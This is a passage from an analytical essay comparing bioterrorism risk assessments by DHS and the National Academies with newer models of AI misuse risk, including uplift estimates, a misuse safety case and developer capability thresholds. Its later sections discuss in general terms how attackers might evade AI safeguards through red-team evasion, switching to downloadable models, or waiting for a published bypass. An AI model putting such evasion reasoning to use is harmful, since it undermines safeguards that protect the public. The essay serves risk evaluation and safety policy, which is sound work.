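He does this for three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or related subjects, and about 200 million others. He then repeats the calculation for a future AI system that can coach people in the laboratory and help them plan an attack. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% if nobody added safeguards.

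Anyone can check this against his summary table, but the table's label for factor O is probably a slip. It defines O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped" and gives 67% for the PhDs and 33% for the other two groups, which would make the best-trained attackers the most likely to get caught. The calculation below treats O as the share who get through.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
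|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus: now → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Get through | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people: now → with AI | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts that get through, per 1,000 years: now → with AI | 6.0 → 12.1 | 2.0 → 43.6 | 0.7 → 13.2 |

The bottom row adds up to 8.7 attempts per 1,000 years now and 68.8 with AI. Righetti assumes that 20% of these would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.17% now and 1.4% with AI. The literal reading of O gives 0.17% and 2.4%, which are further from his results.

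The remaining gap probably comes from how Righetti combined the factors. He gave them ranges, drew values from the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, and reported the median result, which can differ from the product of the central values in the table.

The gap between a median and a mean is easier to see in the death tolls. Multiplying his 0.15% by the 2.5 million deaths in the table gives 3,750 a year, but he reports 2,000. He estimates that an epidemic would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. If the estimate follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by powers of ten, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. The table's 2.5 million therefore looks like a mean, while the 2,000 he reports is a median.

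This matters to anyone who uses the results to weigh costs against benefits. Righetti calls his yearly figures "expected deaths", but an expected value is a mean. If his final results are also roughly lognormal, the means would be about four times the medians, or some 8,000 deaths a year now and 58,000 with AI, an increase of about 50,000 instead of the 12,000 he reports. By this rough calculation from his published ranges, the choice of average can matter as much as a disputed factor. The BTRA ranked agents by their means, so it avoided this problem.

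In Righetti's estimate, AI makes more people capable of an attack and doubles the rate of attempts among people without a biology PhD. Without the doubling, the recomputed chance with AI would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%, so nearly half of the increase depends on an assumption about motives.

However, factor O is the same with and without AI, even though one of the two abilities in the scenario is help with planning, which could include avoiding the police. The estimate would be too low if AI made attackers harder to catch, and too high if it led novices to leave more traces.

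Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's:

| | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic now | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance with AI | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year now | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 |

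The reviewers were commenting on his analysis, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had worked independently. The ranges also overlap heavily. The top of his range for today, 1.4%, is higher than his central estimate for a world with the more capable AI. He and his reviewers agree that AI of this kind would raise the risk several times over, but they are much less sure how large the risk is today.

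### SaferAI's general method

Righetti built his model for one scenario. For SaferAI, Murray and colleagues propose a procedure for building such models for many kinds of harm:

1. Choose a set of scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
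3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different levels of the indicators.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times and combine them into a distribution of yearly damage.

The assessor can then say, for example, that "there is a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". This avoids choosing between a mean and a median, and it distinguishes a frequent small loss from a rare huge one. Officials can also compare the result with limits in other fields. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

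Murray and colleagues expect that the method may need changes for fields other than computer crime. One change would probably be to how it counts repeated attempts. Multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes per year makes sense for criminal gangs that break into companies again and again. It makes less sense for biological attacks, because the police would pursue the attackers after the first one. SaferAI's formula does not have the BTRA's mathematical error, but for biological attacks it would need the same doubtful assumption that one attack is much like the next.

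Wisakanto and colleagues take a simpler approach and multiply only three probabilities: that a dangerous ability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that harm follows. They give the result as a wide band instead of a precise figure. Using so few factors leaves fewer places to make a mistake, but the result does not show which step of an attack a safeguard should block.

### Shared skill, other routes and extra steps

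Multiplying the chances of success at each step can give the wrong overall probability even when each estimate is careful, partly because a group that is good at one step is often good at the next. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and have an 80% chance at each of three steps, while the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. If the steps are independent within each group, the average chance of completing all three is actually 26%.

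| | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled groups | 80% | 51.2% |
| Unskilled groups | 20% | 0.8% |
| All groups, correct average | | 26% |
| All groups, multiplying the average chances | 50% | 12.5% |

The formula gives the right answer if the assessor uses the right conditional probabilities. Most groups that pass the first step are skilled, so the average chance of success among the remaining groups rises to 68% at the second step and 76% at the third. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives 26%. But an expert who considers each step separately will probably estimate 50% for all three.

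This error can exaggerate the effect of AI while also understating the risk. If a chatbot raises the unskilled groups' chance from 20% to 30% at each step, the average chance per step rises from 50% to 55%. The product of the averages then rises by a third, but the correct figure rises by only 4% because unskilled groups still almost never complete all three steps.

The BTRA made some probabilities depend on the type of group, but the chance of interception during production or the attack did not depend on anything else in the tree. The most capable group was therefore as likely to get caught at those points as the least capable. Righetti avoids much of this problem by giving each of his three groups its own skill, chance of getting through and rate of attempts. But people within a group still differ, and the few graduates who could make a virus may also be better than other graduates at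 planning. Walsh drew a score for each step from all participants' answers, and if he drew them independently, he lost any link between one person's scores on different steps.

Multiplying the stages also underestimates the chance of success when a group can try more than one method. In the three-step tree with chances of 20%, 10% and 50%, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If the group can try three independent ways of completing the middle step, each with a 10% chance, its chance at that step rises to 27%, and the attack succeeds 2.7% of the time. In the BTRA, a group that failed to make its agent dropped out of the tree. A chatbot that suggests another method after a failure would raise the chance of success in this way, and a test of only one method would miss the increase.

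Dividing an attack into more steps tends to lower the overall probability too. An expert who gives each step a 90% chance implies a 73% chance of success with three steps, but only 17% with 17 steps. To reach 73% with 17 steps, the average would have to be 98%, and people may hesitate to give such high figures to steps they have never seen anybody complete. The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that an AI system is safe. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim supporting it. If ten independent claims are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is only about 90%.

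### Old faults in the AI models

Walsh, Righetti and SaferAI all state results in absolute numbers, so an improvement that lowered every risk equally would be visible. Righetti also keeps the calculation short, following advice from the literature on the BTRA. He put his model online, where readers can change a factor and see the new result. The 2008 committee had asked DHS for this kind of tool.

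SaferAI and the BTRA's defenders both draw on Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper. Murray and colleagues cite it, and so do the two risk analysts whose defence of event trees DHS sent to the National Academies.

The AI risk models from Righetti and SaferAI both include an estimate of the number of attempted attacks per year, which the committee told DHS to stop using. A yearly risk can't be calculated without this number, but it has the least data behind it of any factor. In Righetti's model, the risk is proportional to it, so if people are ten times less willing to attack than he assumes, the risk is ten times lower.

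For the BTRA, DHS had planned to model disease spread in more detail than its data could support, whereas Walsh uses one invented number for harm and Righetti uses a single wide range. A range is an honest way to treat something so uncertain, but it doesn't help an official judge vaccines or early detection, which work by reducing the harm. Righetti uses the same range with and without AI in this scenario, which is reasonable for an AI system that only teaches existing skills. When he adds the discovery of new viruses, his estimate rises from 14,000 to 50,000 deaths a year.

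All three models also use fixed probabilities for what attackers do, as the BTRA did. Righetti's model lets the rate of attempts rise when AI makes an attack easier, but its attackers don't change their plans when a government or an AI company adds a safeguard.

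## Attackers who adapt to defences

The committee that reviewed the 2006 BTRA objected mainly that it treated terrorists' choices as chance events, like the failure of a pump, although terrorists study the defences before they act. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, points out that the probabilities of terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much harm an attack would do, although terrorists choose methods and targets largely for the harm they would cause. The event tree also treated the government's own choices as chance events.

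In the draft that DHS quotes, the committee wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would describe what the attacker wants, what he can do and what he can see, and then calculate which attack suits him best.

Parnell and colleagues argued that the BTRA's method would have made the risk of the September 11 attacks look insignificant. Experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to airliners as the weapon, and the method would have multiplied both by the number of deaths. The example is less convincing than it sounds, because a small probability for one detailed scenario among thousands need not be a mistake, and a model of a calculating attacker would have done better only if someone had included hijacked airliners among the attacker's options.

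### When the attack moves

An invented example shows the difference the objection makes. An official can afford one of three defences for two sites. Experts have put the probability that terrorists would choose site 1 at 70% and site 2 at 30%.

| Defence | Deaths if site 1 is the target | Deaths if site 2 is the target | Expected deaths with fixed 70% and 30% | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier site |
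|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Guard site 1 heavily | 200 | 800 | 380 | 800 |
| Guard both sites lightly | 600 | 500 | 570 | 600 |
| Stock medicines that can go to either site | 500 | 400 | 470 | 500 |

With fixed probabilities, the official should guard site 1, because that appears to save 560 lives. But an attacker who sees the guards and wants as many deaths as possible will go to site 2 and kill 800 people, so the guards save only 200. The medicines are the best purchase against him, because he cannot avoid them by changing his target.

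### Three models in which the attacker chooses

The committee offered three ways to calculate the attacker's choice. The simplest, the Bioterrorist Decision Model, modified the BTRA's event tree. Analysts would treat each of the terrorist's decisions as a choice instead of a chance event, and solve the tree assuming he always takes the branch with the highest expected damage. American defences and luck would remain chance events, since the terrorist cannot be sure of either. DHS would also make the committee's other simplifications, including dropping the stage for attack frequency. DHS could keep much of its existing work and run the model on commercial software.

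One drawback is that the model gives all-or-nothing answers. In the example with no defence, it would put the probability of an attack on site 1 at 100%. If the estimate for site 2 were just over a quarter too low, correcting it would reduce that probability to zero. Real terrorists are seldom that predictable, and the experts' estimates of 70% and 30% at least allowed for some doubt. Without the frequency stage, the attacker in the model also always attacks something, so the model cannot show that a defence has persuaded him to give up.

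The second proposal came from Gerald Brown, Matthew Carlyle and Kevin Wood of the Naval Postgraduate School. They had started from military models in which the United States was the attacker, and after 2001 the Defense Department had them reverse the roles. They had since built more than a hundred prototypes. The version for bioterrorism has three levels:

1. The government chooses a set of defences that it can afford, and these are large enough for the attacker to notice.
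2. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack that does the most damage, within the limits of his own money and technology.
3. The government reduces the damage with whatever it bought in the first step.

The computer searches for the set of defences that leaves the smallest damage after the attacker makes his best choice. The last column of the table shows this calculation, done by hand, for three options. The third step matters because an official cannot distribute a vaccine after an attack unless somebody bought it beforehand. The committee called the model very conservative because it is used to plan for the worst attack, and thought good managers should plan the same way.

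The third proposal was a game-theoretic model. Analysts would make a table of the losses from each attack under each defence. Because those losses are uncertain, they would draw values at random many times and work out the best choices for both sides each time. An attack that is best in some draws but not others gets a probability between zero and one, which avoids an all-or-nothing answer. The National Academies admitted that nobody knew how long the calculation would take for a problem of realistic size, and that the model could not yet be used to choose among whole sets of defences.

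The committee thought none of the three would be enough alone. It compared them with the BTRA on each of its 13 recommendations, and all three did much better. Brown was a member of the committee, so it was partly assessing his own model.

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009), by the committee's chairman and two colleagues, presents a working model that combines several of these ideas. The defender invests, the attacker chooses, and the defender responds, while chance affects how well the attack goes, whether anyone detects it and how many people it harms. One calculation gives both the baseline risk and how much each investment would reduce it, which the BTRA could not easily provide. Because the data were notional, the results show that such a model can run on a bioterrorism problem but do not indicate which real agents or defences deserve priority.

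### The case for keeping probabilities

In May 2008 DHS asked two risk analysts, army officer Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt of the University of Southern California, to answer the criticism. They wrote a short defence of probabilistic methods and polled seven specialists about it. Five of them, John Garrick, Ralph Keeney, Elizabeth Paté-Cornell, Robin Keller and Henry Willis, agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees were useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using only these methods and wanted to add others, including some the committee had suggested.

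The poll shows that not everyone in the profession shared the committee's view, but it provides little evidence about the BTRA. The questions dealt with the methods in general because those polled did not necessarily know the BTRA. The defence they were commenting on also cited earlier work by four of the five who agreed, and Keeney had written some of his with von Winterfeldt. The committee might also have accepted a claim as modest as "useful", since it had proposed decision models in addition to event trees.

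The argument is better than the poll. Ezell and von Winterfeldt accept that terrorists adapt. They propose that experts estimate the probabilities of attacks under present defences, then estimate them again whenever the government adds a defence. For example, they say that devices protecting airliners from shoulder-fired missiles would discourage terrorists from trying such missiles. They also argue that experts can compare how likely attacks are even when they cannot estimate the probability of each. Few would claim to know the chance of a radiological attack within ten years, but many would say it is likelier than a nuclear one because it is easier.

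Ezell, Bennett and colleagues made the case at greater length in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Steven Bennett had prepared the DHS presentation that answered the committee's interim report. Ezell and colleagues wrote that game theory and other newer tools might help with adaptive attackers, but they saw "no fundamental difference" between estimating the probability of a terrorist's action and that of a natural hazard. Both estimates depend on what the experts currently know.

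Asking the experts again works for one new defence. In the invented example, they would see the guards at site 1 and move most of the probability to site 2, and the official would discover the mistake. But a government choosing which of ten defences to buy has 1,024 combinations to compare, and the BTRA already needed thousands of probabilities for each agent under one set of defences. A model that calculates the attacker's choice can evaluate every combination without another meeting. This is a stronger argument for the committee's approach than the claim that experts cannot think like terrorists.

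The committee's models also need to know what the attacker wants, a different input that is hard to get as well. The committee assumed that the attacker tries to maximise whatever the government tries to minimise. It cited a captured training manual as evidence that this was true of al-Qaeda, and acknowledged that other terrorists might have other priorities. It added that a mistake about the attacker's goals would work in the defender's favour. This is true of the last column of the table, where 400 people die instead of 500 if the official buys the medicines and the attacker prefers site 2 for its symbolic value.

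The BTRA was meant to rank agents, and that ranking depends on what analysts think the attacker wants. If they think he wants deaths when he really wants publicity or economic damage, the model can put his preferred agent near the bottom of the list. A model that calculates the attacker's choice therefore requires analysts to judge his aims instead of predicting his actions directly. Those aims are probably easier to judge for an organisation that issues manuals than for a lone individual who has told nobody.

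### What the attacker can find out

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replied to Ezell's article. It mainly argues that an attacker acts on his own information and may learn things that the government's experts do not know. Asking those experts again does not solve this, however good they are.

In the first example, an attacker has two possible plans, each of which would kill a million people if it worked. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. The government can defend heavily against one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts each death toll to 200,000. Everyone knows these figures. The attacker wants only to succeed, so the experts predict he will choose plan B. But if he can test B beforehand and find out whether it will work, he carries out B 60% of the time and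 switches to A the other 40%.

| Defence | Expected lives saved if he simply chooses B | Expected lives saved if he can test B first |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily against B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Partly against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The best defence depends on whether the attacker can do research, even though neither side's initial estimates were wrong. Better information can also make the attacker less dangerous. If he can test both plans, 28% of the time he finds that neither will work and does not attack.

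The second example uses invented records of past attacks. The government sees only the bottom row of these records, while the attackers also know which of them were well trained.

| | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

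B is the easier attack for both groups. A looks four times as likely to succeed in the bottom row only because mostly elite attackers have used it. If the government responds by strengthening its defences against A, and this pushes everybody towards B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to about 49%. A company that ranked its safeguards by past cases of misuse could make the same mistake.

Brown and Cox recommend defences that hold up reasonably well under every set of probabilities the attacker might be acting on. They would also spend more on making infrastructure recover quickly, which helps after any attack. The weakness of this advice is that somebody has to decide which possibilities to include. A very long list spreads protection thinly, while choosing a short one requires the expert judgement that Brown and Cox distrust. They also cite research in which experts did slightly worse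 than random guessing at predicting what foreign leaders and fighters would do. That now seems too pessimistic as a general rule, given the superforecasters' record, though that record does not cover bioterrorist attacks.

### A safety case for an AI assistant

AI developers have to account for adaptive attackers when they add safeguards to a model that could help with a weapon. They increasingly set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot give dangerous help. In a control case, the developer accepts that it could and argues that safeguards prevent this. How attackers adapt matters much more for a control case, because an inability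 case does not rely on safeguards that they could get around.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a control case for an imaginary developer. They consider only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would make.
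2. A red team, paid for success, tries to get useful answers despite the safeguards. The developer records how much time each member needs and adds an allowance for the time lost when an account is banned.
3. Experts estimate a novice's chance of success for each amount of time invested, first without the assistant and then with an unrestricted version.
4. The developer adds the time spent on evasion to the second estimate, because a novice who spends days getting around safeguards has fewer days for everything else.
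5. The result, combined with how long novices are willing to persist, the number of attempts a year and the harm per success, gives a yearly risk. Subtracting the risk without the assistant leaves the assistant's uplift.

(The printed formula for the risk without the assistant contains the success rate for the unrestricted assistant. This must be a slip, since it would make the uplift negative for any safeguard that slows people down.)

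The developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below a limit set in advance. After release, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses, and the developer has a month to repair them or restrict access before the risk passes the limit. This sequence of defence, attack and response resembles the committee's three-level model. But Clymer and colleagues cite none of the literature on bioterrorism assessment, so there is no documented link.

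This is more realistic than the BTRA in one respect, because the red team looks for new methods as the safeguards change, whereas the BTRA's experts gave each checkpoint a fixed chance of stopping an attack. But the attacker's plan does not change. The number of attempts each year and the time novices are willing to spend are both fixed, and novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unrestricted assistant, however long each one takes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think the developer can choose all of them cautiously enough to avoid understating the risk.

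### Switching to another system

The formula does not account for attackers who find one assistant too troublesome and use something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice will spend 100 days on an attempt. His chance of success is 2% without AI, 4% with a weaker model that another developer has released for anyone to download, and 6% with an unrestricted assistant. With the unrestricted assistant, his chance grows evenly over the 100 days.

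| Time lost to evasion for each day of useful work | Chance of success if he keeps using the assistant | If he can also work without AI | If he can also use the downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| One day | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Four days | 1.2% | 2% | 4% |

In the last row, the formula implies that releasing the assistant makes novices less dangerous, because they spend time on evasion. A sensible novice would give up on the assistant and still have his 2% chance. The developer can easily correct this by using the chance without the assistant as the minimum estimate.

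The downloadable model is harder to deal with because, once it is available, stronger safeguards on the assistant cannot reduce the novice's chance below 4%, just as guarding site 1 could not reduce the toll below 800. Clymer and colleagues define the baseline as a world in which this assistant is unavailable, so a developer could include rival systems in the baseline. The baseline would then be 4%, and the unrestricted assistant's uplift would fall from four percentage points to two.

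That figure is the right one for deciding whether one company should release one assistant, but it is a poor guide to the total risk. If two companies offer equally capable assistants without safeguards, each can truthfully report an uplift of zero because the other's product is available, even though together they have raised the novice's chance from 2% to 6%. A regulator who wants the total would have to compare the present with a situation in which neither product exists, which no single developer has a reason to do.

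A developer also cannot recall an openly released model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company that runs its assistant on its own computers can restrict access within a month, as the safety case requires. Clymer and colleagues cover only assistants that the developer hosts, and they leave out the argument that open models could offset the danger they pose by strengthening society's defences.

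Attackers may also switch weapons. The safety case relies on a claim, supported by expert assessment, that the assistant can add serious risk through only one route to harm. If the experts have missed a second route, safeguards on the first may push people towards it. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are unusually easy to get answered, on the theory that people who fail with those will fail with the rest. This helps if the developer can tell which requests are easiest, but Clymer and colleagues concede that wide areas with many routes to harm are hard to cover.

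Attackers can also wait. Clymer and colleagues simulated the publication of a method that defeats all the safeguards. In their simulation the risk takes three months to pass the limit, which gives a developer that reacts within one month plenty of time. But they assume that the publication does not change when people begin their attempts. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who acts only when his chance of success is high enough, and such an attacker might start the day the method appears. If many did, the risk would rise sooner than in the simulation. A one-month response might still be fast enough if an attempt takes several months and the AI's help stops partway through. It would be too slow for any harm that needs only a few answers from the AI, which Clymer and colleagues also regard as an unsolved problem.

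None of this accounts for attackers who give up before they start. Safeguards and the fear of being reported may deter some people, in which case assuming a fixed number of attempts overstates the risk. Righetti's attempt rates also leave out this deterrence.

### Target choice in SaferAI's models

Cybercriminals constantly change targets, so one might expect models of cybercrime to handle adaptation better. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for SaferAI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models follow SaferAI's general method and let AI change every factor, including the number of attempts, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increases.

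They also define a "target uplift", the extent to which AI lets criminals go after larger, richer or better defended victims, and examine it for two scenarios, one about ransomware and one about disrupting infrastructure. This improves on fixed probabilities because it allows a stronger attacker to choose a different victim. But it doesn't model how criminals respond to better defences, such as a gang that attacks a hospital instead of a bank after the bank improves its security.

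Each scenario also has its own model, with no link to the others. Suppose 60 gangs use ransomware and 40 commit another kind of fraud, and AI makes ransomware so much easier that 20 of the 40 switch to it. An analyst who updates only the ransomware model will count 80 gangs there and still count 40 in the other model, for a total of 120 when there are only 100. That total would overstate the risk, and an official who compared the models one by one might not notice that the gangs had switched. The same could happen with separate models of biological and chemical attacks.

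Murray and colleagues describe their models as "static, forward-looking mappings" from test scores to harm. An assessor can enter a new AI system's scores and get a new estimate without consulting the experts again, but that estimate still assumes that companies, police and criminals otherwise behave as the experts expected when they answered.

Their survey suggests where such assumptions are weakest. Nine security specialists estimated the factors for one scenario, and they disagreed much more about the effect of AI on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attempts has no upper limit. But the numbers of attackers and attempts also depend mostly on what criminals decide to do, which cannot be learned by testing a model.

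## From assessment to decision: material threats and capability thresholds

An official with an estimate of risk still has to decide whether to act on it. After 2001, Congress created a procedure for deciding whether to buy a vaccine or drug against a particular agent. AI developers have since written procedures for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

### From a plausible attack to a contract

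Drug companies had little reason to develop medicines for diseases that almost nobody catches. Under the Project BioShield Act of July 2004, the government could promise to buy such a medicine up to eight years before delivery. Congress had already set aside $5.593 billion for purchases over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007) and a government web page titled *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)* describe the steps:

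1. DHS consults 30 to 40 specialists about one agent and works out a plausible attack, including how the attackers would obtain, produce and spread it and what the weather would be. From this it estimates how many people the attack would expose, and to what dose. This study is a material threat assessment.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether the agent threatens the US population enough to affect national security. If so, the Secretary signs a material threat determination.
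3. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses the exposure figures to estimate how many people would fall ill, need a hospital or die. It then considers whether an effective medicine exists and whether to buy one.
4. The two secretaries jointly ask the President for permission to spend the money. President Bush delegated this approval to the White House budget director.
5. HHS decides how much it needs and in what form, signs a contract with a company, and pays when the company delivers.

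Anthrax went through all five steps. DHS made its determination in 2004, and HHS then signed an $878 million contract for a new vaccine, the largest in the programme. HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006 after the company missed a milestone. That month Congress changed the rules so that HHS could pay up to half the price at earlier milestones, because companies bore the whole risk of a product failing in development. According to GAO's *Project BioShield Act* (2009), HHS by then had an older, licensed anthrax vaccine available through the programme and two treatments in development, and was inviting proposals for another new vaccine.

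### What a determination leaves out

DHS bases a material threat determination on whether an attack could happen and how many people it would expose, but not on how likely anyone is to carry it out. This is why HHS objected in 2011 when GAO described the underlying studies as risk assessments.

Suppose DHS finds that a plausible attack with either of two agents would expose 100,000 people. Intelligence analysts expect an attack with the first agent about once in 50 years and with the second about once in 50,000 years (invented figures). Both agents could receive a material threat determination, and the two documents might read much the same. The Congressional Research Service notes that a determination does not state an agent's relative risk or its priority for purchases, and does not oblige the government to buy anything.

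There is a reasonable case for leaving likelihood out at this stage, because the estimates of terrorists' intentions were the weakest part of the BTRA, and a country that waits for evidence of a plot will not have time to develop a vaccine. But someone still has to choose among the agents that qualify, and that choice will depend on some view of likelihood, even if it is unstated.

The BTRA's ranking was supposed to help with that choice, but DHS issued its first determinations in 2004, more than a year before it finished the BTRA. These covered anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxins, and radiological and nuclear agents. DHS issued nine more in September 2006, about eight months after the BTRA reached the White House. The Congressional Research Service says that the ranking helped DHS decide which agents to assess. The later government web page describes a set procedure in which DHS starts with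 the highest-ranked agents and writes a scenario for each.

The National Academies' committee had presumed the reverse, that DHS used material threat assessments to inform the BTRA, but nobody had briefed it on those assessments. Information could have flowed both ways, since a detailed scenario for one agent would be useful in a model of 28 agents. If so, the two studies were not independent checks on each other.

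The ranking had little visible effect on purchases for several years. By July 2009 HHS had supported seven medical products under the Act, all for the four threats of 2004. *Project BioShield* (Gottron 2010), a later Congressional Research Service report, put the total in January 2010 at about $2 billion, again for those four. The delay does not prove that officials ignored the BTRA, because contracts take years to prepare and HHS had plans for the other nine agents. But most of what the country bought in the first five years followed from judgements DHS had made without the ranking.

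HHS could also get a medicine without a material threat determination. Its plans included volatile nerve agents, which had no determination in 2009, and it paid for that work from other funds. Congress cancelled or moved $1.05 billion of the BioShield money, about 19%. It moved $137 million to pandemic influenza and $884 million to basic research on countermeasures and their advanced development.

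DHS and HHS ran the system for eight years without written procedures for producing the assessments. HHS officials complained that DHS did not involve them consistently, and GAO recommended a timetable for written procedures. GAO later recorded that the two departments signed joint guidance on assessments and determinations in October and November 2012. However, DHS put on hold a separate GAO recommendation about how staff should use the risk assessments.

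### A ranking without a size

The National Academies' committee had a more basic objection to using the BTRA to guide spending. DHS reported only each agent's share of the total risk. It did not give the total even to the committee, so the reviewers could not check or reproduce any of the results. The committee wrote that normalizing the risks in this way "damages the results irreparably" for decisions about managing risk.

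The table shows what the missing number can hide. It gives invented figures for the same three agents in two countries.

| Agent | Country 1: expected deaths a year | Country 1: share of risk | Country 2: expected deaths a year | Country 2: share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 600 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 400 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

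A chart of the shares would look identical in both countries, although the risk in the first is a thousand times greater. Suppose a vaccine programme costing $50 million a year would halve the deaths from agent A. It would save 500 lives a year in the first country, at $100,000 each, and one life every two years in the second, at $100 million. The programme is probably worth funding in the first country but not in the second.

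The committee did not know why DHS had normalized the results. It guessed that DHS had meant well and wanted to soften the stark numbers, though DHS attributed the decision to the wishes of senior officials. Secrecy was not a good reason, because both versions would have been classified.

Relative figures are enough for some purposes. If medicines cost about the same and work about equally well, an official dividing a fixed sum among them can start with agent A in either country. HHS was roughly in this position, since Congress had fixed the BioShield fund at $5.6 billion in October 2003, before any BTRA existed. But the ranking could not show whether that was too much or too little, or whether the next billion would save more lives if spent on hospitals.

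A material threat assessment gives an absolute number of people but no probability, while the BTRA included probabilities but reported no absolute numbers. An official who read both would still not know how many deaths a year to expect from anthrax.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

The committee also wanted DHS to connect the assessment to possible actions. The National Academies described risk analysis as formulating the problem, assessing the risk, understanding how people perceive it, communicating it and managing it. DHS had put most of its effort into assessing the risk.

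A ranking of agents can lead to the wrong purchase even when every number is correct. The committee gave the example of a simple, cheap action that would reduce the harm from several infectious diseases, none of them near the top of the list. An official who worked down the list would never consider it. In the invented figures above, a measure that halves the deaths from both B and C is as good as one that halves the deaths from A, and is the better purchase if it costs less.

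DHS produced a separate list of priorities for developing medicines. It compared each agent's expected deaths with how well existing medicines worked, but did not consider how close researchers were to a better one. DHS could therefore rank an agent for which no useful research existed above one for which a modest grant might have produced a better medicine. The committee recommended that DHS look for the set of investments that would reduce total risk the most within a budget, which is what its models of adaptive attackers were meant to do.

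### Capability thresholds for biology

AI developers usually start from the action they would take. Most have published safety frameworks with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, which state that if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will take certain precautions. The National Academies' 2025 study of AI and biology also recommended an if-then strategy, but its trigger would lead officials to make a new assessment, not add safeguards.

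In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of three leading developers. The table paraphrases the biology thresholds.

| Developer and framework | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model significantly helps more capable attackers, such as moderately funded teams with experts, to cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
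| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, to create known biological or chemical threats | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering without a human |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None published |

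At the lower level, the three developers worry about much the same person, someone with limited training who wants to make a known weapon. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model enables people to do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether that help increases expected harm. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if hardly anyone wanted to use it for an attack.

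OpenAI's 2021 baseline is unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the full definition, which assumes unlimited access to that year's tools. OpenAI therefore cannot conclude that its model adds nothing just because a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. This avoids the problem, described in the previous section, that two companies can each truthfully report no uplift. Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI does consider what other companies are doing when it estimates the additional risk from its own model.

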